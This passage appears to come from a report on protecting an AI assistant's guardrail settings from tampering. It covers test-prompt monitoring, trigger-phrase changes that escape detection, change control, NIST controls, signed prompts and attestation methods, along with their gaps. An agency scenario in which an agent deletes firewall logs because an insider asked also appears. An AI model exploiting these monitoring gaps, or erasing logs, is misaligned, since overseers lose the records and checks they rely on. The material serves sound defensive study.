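| Filter loosened | 12% | 44% | 96% |
| Filter deleted | 20% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
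| More severe tampering | 30% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

With 20 prompts a night, the bank would have about a 90% chance of detecting the loosened filter within four nights, provided the results on different nights are independent. The results won't be independent if the bank sends the same 20 prompts each time, because a prompt will probably give the same result from one night to the next. Choosing each night's prompts at random from a larger collection would make the results more independent.

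An alarm can have causes other than tampering, such as a model update by the provider or a change to the program that judges the answers. The next step is to compare the settings with their approved copies. If they all match, the cause may be outside the stored settings, for example in model weights that someone has altered in memory.

The test would also miss a filter that somebody had made too strict, because the filter would still block all 20 harmful requests, which looks like a perfect result. To detect this, the bank needs a second set of harmless requests and an alarm for when the assistant refuses too many of them.

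The test almost always misses a change that acts only on a trigger, such as a phrase that activates an altered chat template. If none of the 20 prompts contains the phrase, the chance of an alarm stays at 0.7%.

Suppose instead that one test prompt in 2,000 happens to contain the phrase, and that the phrase always leads to a harmful answer. The average success rate rises only to about 2.05%, and the chance of an alarm on a given night rises only to 0.76%. The bank would need about 6,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once. At the normal rate, around 120 of those prompts would succeed anyway, so one more harmful answer wouldn't stand out.

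## Which protections against tampering have been tested?

Most protections against tampering come from ordinary change control, a company's rules for who may change a computer system and how. Researchers have tested few of these protections on language-model systems, apart from the locked agent settings described earlier. They have built and measured several forms of attestation, but mostly tested them against simple attacks or no attacks at all.

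### Change control at the bank

Suppose an engineer at the bank wants to raise the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 because it blocks too many honest complaints. She writes the new value in a file in the code repository and explains why. A colleague reviews the change, the deployment software applies it, and the repository keeps the old value so the bank can restore it. Neither engineer's login can change the live filter. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which people and programs should have only the access their work requires.

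An intruder now needs two logins instead of one. Suppose each engineer has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of losing her login to an intruder in a given year. If either login could change the filter, the yearly risk would be about 4%. If a change needs both and the thefts are independent, the risk is 0.04%. They probably aren't independent, because an intruder with one account can use it to send the other engineer convincing messages. If that raises the chance of getting the second login to 25%, the risk of losing both is 0.5%.

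The second person also has to understand the change, which is harder when "high" means strict on one cloud service and loose on another. Review doesn't help if somebody can bypass it, as xAI said someone did with Grok's prompt in May 2025. Only the bank's deployment software should therefore be able to write to the live settings, which makes that software a valuable target.

Signatures protect settings that an intruder can reach directly. The deployment software uses a private key to compute a signature for each approved system prompt, and the assistant loads a prompt only if its signature is valid. An intruder who edits the prompt in the database can't produce a valid signature for the new text without the key. The intruder could still restore an older, weaker prompt whose signature is still valid, so the assistant should also check the version number.

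The bank can set a rule in its organisation's main cloud account that blocks every login in the account running the assistant from making the most dangerous changes. An administrator of the assistant's account then could not delete the filter or switch off the log. If the rule also covers updates to the filter, it needs an exception for the deployment software. Anyone who controls the main account can remove the rule.

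### Official guidance

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, long predates current language models. Its control on configuration changes, CM-3, requires an organisation to review proposed changes, approve or reject them, keep records and monitor the result, according to CSF Tools' *CM-3*. NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact.

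NIST is now writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the existing controls suit AI systems because the methods for managing risk are similar to those for any software. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists configuration settings among the components to protect. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

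The most detailed text so far is a draft outline that NIST (2026) issued in January. It assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. The table shows which controls against tampering appear in that baseline and in the draft.

| Control | What it requires | Moderate baseline | January 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | Least privilege | Yes | Yes |
| CM-3 | Review, approval and records of changes | Yes | Yes |
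| CM-5 | Limits on who can make changes | Yes | Yes |
| SI-7 | Integrity checks on software and information | Yes | Yes |
| CM-5(4) | Two people to carry out chosen changes | No | No |
| CM-3(8) | Preventing or restricting configuration changes | No | No |
| CM-14 | Signed components | No | No |

Neither the baseline nor the draft includes the three controls closest to two-person changes, organisation-level denial and signed settings. A bank could follow both and still let one administrator loosen the filter alone, as long as somebody had approved the change on paper.

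The draft's list is incomplete, and it covers predictive AI. NIST has yet to publish the volumes on generative AI and agents, and plans to finish the series in 2027. But the omissions may remain, because NIST chooses controls based on the attacks in its AI 100-2 taxonomy, which has no category for write access to guardrail settings.

Cyber-security agencies have been more specific about agents. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre and five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one of its scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. Several of the agencies' recommendations bear directly on tampering:

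- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, override their guardrails or write to logs.
- System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.
- A person should review any request to delete logs before it takes effect.
- Operators should be able to return to an earlier version of the system that worked properly.
- Operators should sign authorised commands, check the integrity of an agent's constraints, and require agents to prove that they run unmodified code.

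The guidance contains no test results for any of this. The agencies also warn that existing security evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use.

### Measures with and without test results

| Measure | Evidence on language-model systems |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Tested on agents, where containers and sandboxes kept attackers from changing settings |
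| Approval by a second person | No test in the studies discussed here. Grok's prompt changed despite a review rule |
| Versioned settings | Cloud companies document how versions work, but the studies discussed here include no attack test |
| Signed prompts | One test, by the designers |
| Organisation-level denial | No test in the studies discussed here |
| Attestation | Simulated tampering, with measurements of speed and cost |

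Some measures work the same way whatever they protect, so the lack of a test on guardrail settings is not a strong reason to doubt them. For example, a cloud service that refuses unauthorised deletions will protect a content filter as it would a payroll file. Tests matter more where the model's behaviour affects the result, such as when an agent has several ways of writing to a file. When a second person must approve changes, the uncertainty is whether they will notice a harmful edit to a system prompt, since the edit may look harmless.

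*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) tests a system that signs prompts so that software can trace where each came from. The system also stores the material around the prompts in a hash chain, where each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an entry breaks the links after it. Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection and no false positives across six categories of attack. They chose the attacks themselves, and Rajagopalan works for a security vendor, so an independent test could well find weaker results. The attacks involved prompt injection and manipulated context, and did not include an administrator changing a filter.

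### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

A customer of the bank can't inspect its servers, so she has to take its word that a filter checked the reply she received. Attestation addresses this problem, which change control does not. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for users to check whether a developer who advertises a well-known guardrail has skipped or altered it.

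1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings in a wrapper program whose source code is public.
2. The wrapper starts in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the computer can't read or change. As the wrapper loads, the environment computes a hash of it, called the measurement, m.
3. The developer loads the agent into the same area. The measurement doesn't include the agent, so its design can stay secret. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and replies through the guardrail.
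4. A user sends a message x and the agent produces a reply r. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), and the environment signs a statement containing m and d.
5. The user checks the signature, compares m with the value she computes from the public source code, and compares d with the hash of her message and the reply.

If all three match, the reply came from a program that contained the stated guardrail. The method would also reveal tampering. If the bank kept its filter threshold in the wrapper and an intruder changed it to 1, the wrapper would have a different m the next time it started.

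### The tests and their costs

Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.1 in Nitro Enclaves, the protected environment that AWS offers. They then simulated three kinds of tampering.

| What they changed | What no longer matched | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | The measurement m | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the signed statement | The signature | 100 of 100 |
| The reply, after signing | The hash d | 100 of 100 |

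Repeating the trial adds little, because a change to the code has a negligible chance of leaving its hash the same. If detection were a matter of luck, 10 successes in 10 trials would give 95% confidence only that the true rate is above 74%. The results are good evidence that the software compares hashes correctly. They don't show how well it would withstand an attacker trying to get around the comparisons, since none of the simulated attackers tried that.

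The protected environment slowed the system down, because data has to pass through encryption and extra network software.

| Task | Ordinary server | Protected environment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter (Llama Guard 3) | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing replies in the content-filter test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact checker (Loki) | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing replies in the fact-checker test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

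Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34%, which matches the two content-filter rows, but the average across all four rows is 30%. The times varied a lot between replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Signing a statement took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. With the content filter, a customer would wait roughly one second longer for a reply, which is acceptable in a chat.

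The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. The ratio is large mainly because the enclave keeps a whole small operating system in memory and so needs a bigger machine. For one server running all the time, the difference is about $130 a month, which might matter to a hobbyist but would hardly matter to a bank.

### What a valid proof leaves open

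A signed statement identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is any good. If an intruder alters the guardrail before it loads, the environment measures the altered version and correctly signs that measurement. The user notices only if she knows the approved value of m. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) adds that a measurement is meaningful only if it can be traced to audited source code that always compiles to the same program.

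Every legitimate update produces a new m, so the bank would have to publish a list of approved values and remove the old ones. An intruder who could add a value to that list could get an altered guardrail accepted. The list therefore needs the same second approver and restricted access as the settings.

The measurement also leaves out important parts of the system. Jin and colleagues treat the system prompt as part of the private agent, so someone could rewrite it without changing m. The bank could cover the prompt too by having the wrapper add a hash of it to each signed statement. Llama Guard ran on an outside service in the tests, so m covered the code that called the filter but not its weights. The bank's filter also runs in a cloud service, so an administrator could loosen it there without changing m.

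The chat version that Jin and colleagues built has another gap because it leaves the user's message out of the hash. A dishonest operator could present a signed reply to one question as the answer to another. Including the message in the hash prevents this, and adding a random number chosen by the user would also stop the operator from reusing a reply when two people ask the same question.

Users also have to trust whoever makes or runs the protected hardware. In these tests, AWS both ran the computers and signed the statements. According to *πCreds* (2026), researchers have shown that an attacker with physical access can extract the signing keys from some protected hardware, and manufacturers don't promise to prevent physical attacks. With such a key, the attacker could sign false statements about any code. This matters most when users distrust a developer who also owns the machine.

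### Attestable audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to show that a model has taken a safety test and that the user is talking to that same model. The method is meant for cases where a company won't reveal its model's weights and an auditor won't reveal the test questions.

Both parties send their material encrypted to a protected environment, which runs the test. The environment signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and adds the statement to a public log. Later, another protected environment loads the model for users, checks that the model's hash matches the log, and signs each reply. The check would fail if the provider had replaced the tested model with a retrained one that no longer refused. Proof-of-Guardrail would not detect that replacement if the model ran on an outside service.

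Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They measured scores, speed and cost. They argued that the system is secure based on its design and did not simulate attacks.

| | Protected environment, compressed model | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 58.9% |
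| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The lower accuracy comes mostly from compressing the model and shortening its input, not from the protected environment. Schnabl and colleagues write that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but their prices give a ratio of about 48. The ratio of 21.7 is for an ordinary processor outside the protected environment, and running inside it roughly doubles the cost.

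These costs are probably out of date. Schnabl and colleagues had to use ordinary processors, and they expected a version on graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protected environments that span several graphics processors, and *πCreds* reports that many language-model workloads now run only slightly slower in such environments.

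| | Proof-of-Guardrail | Attestable audits |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can check | That a named guardrail was running | That the model is the one that got a published score |
| What the hash covers | The wrapper, with the guardrail's code and settings | The model's weights, the test program and the questions |
| Tampering it could miss | A rewritten system prompt or a replaced model | A loosened filter outside the tested system |
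| Simulated tampering | Detected in all 210 trials | None |

Both methods need the operator's cooperation. A bank that rents a model may not get it, but the bank can run a statistical test called model equality testing without the operator's help. The test compares replies from the rented service with replies from a copy of the model known to be genuine. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, using about ten replies per prompt. If the weights aren't public, the bank can only compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but not whether anyone authorised it.

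### Why attestation doesn't stop a jailbreak

A jailbreak changes nothing that attestation checks. Suppose the customer with the staff-training pretext gets another phishing email past the filter. The wrapper's code is still the approved code, so m matches. The hash of the message and reply also matches, and the signature is valid. The customer therefore has genuine proof that the bank's guardrail checked the email, although the guardrail failed to block it.

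Llama Guard 3, the filter that Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. The 46% of unsafe content that it missed would have come with a valid proof.

Publishing a guardrail's source code can help someone jailbreak it. Users need the code to compute m, but an attacker can run it privately and keep trying until something passes. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could do this to give false financial advice with a valid proof attached. They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that have done well in independent testing.

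A valid statement can still help an investigator after a jailbreak. If the bank knows that the approved wrapper produced the phishing email, it can rule out a change to the measured code. It can then examine the conversation and the settings that the measurement didn't cover.
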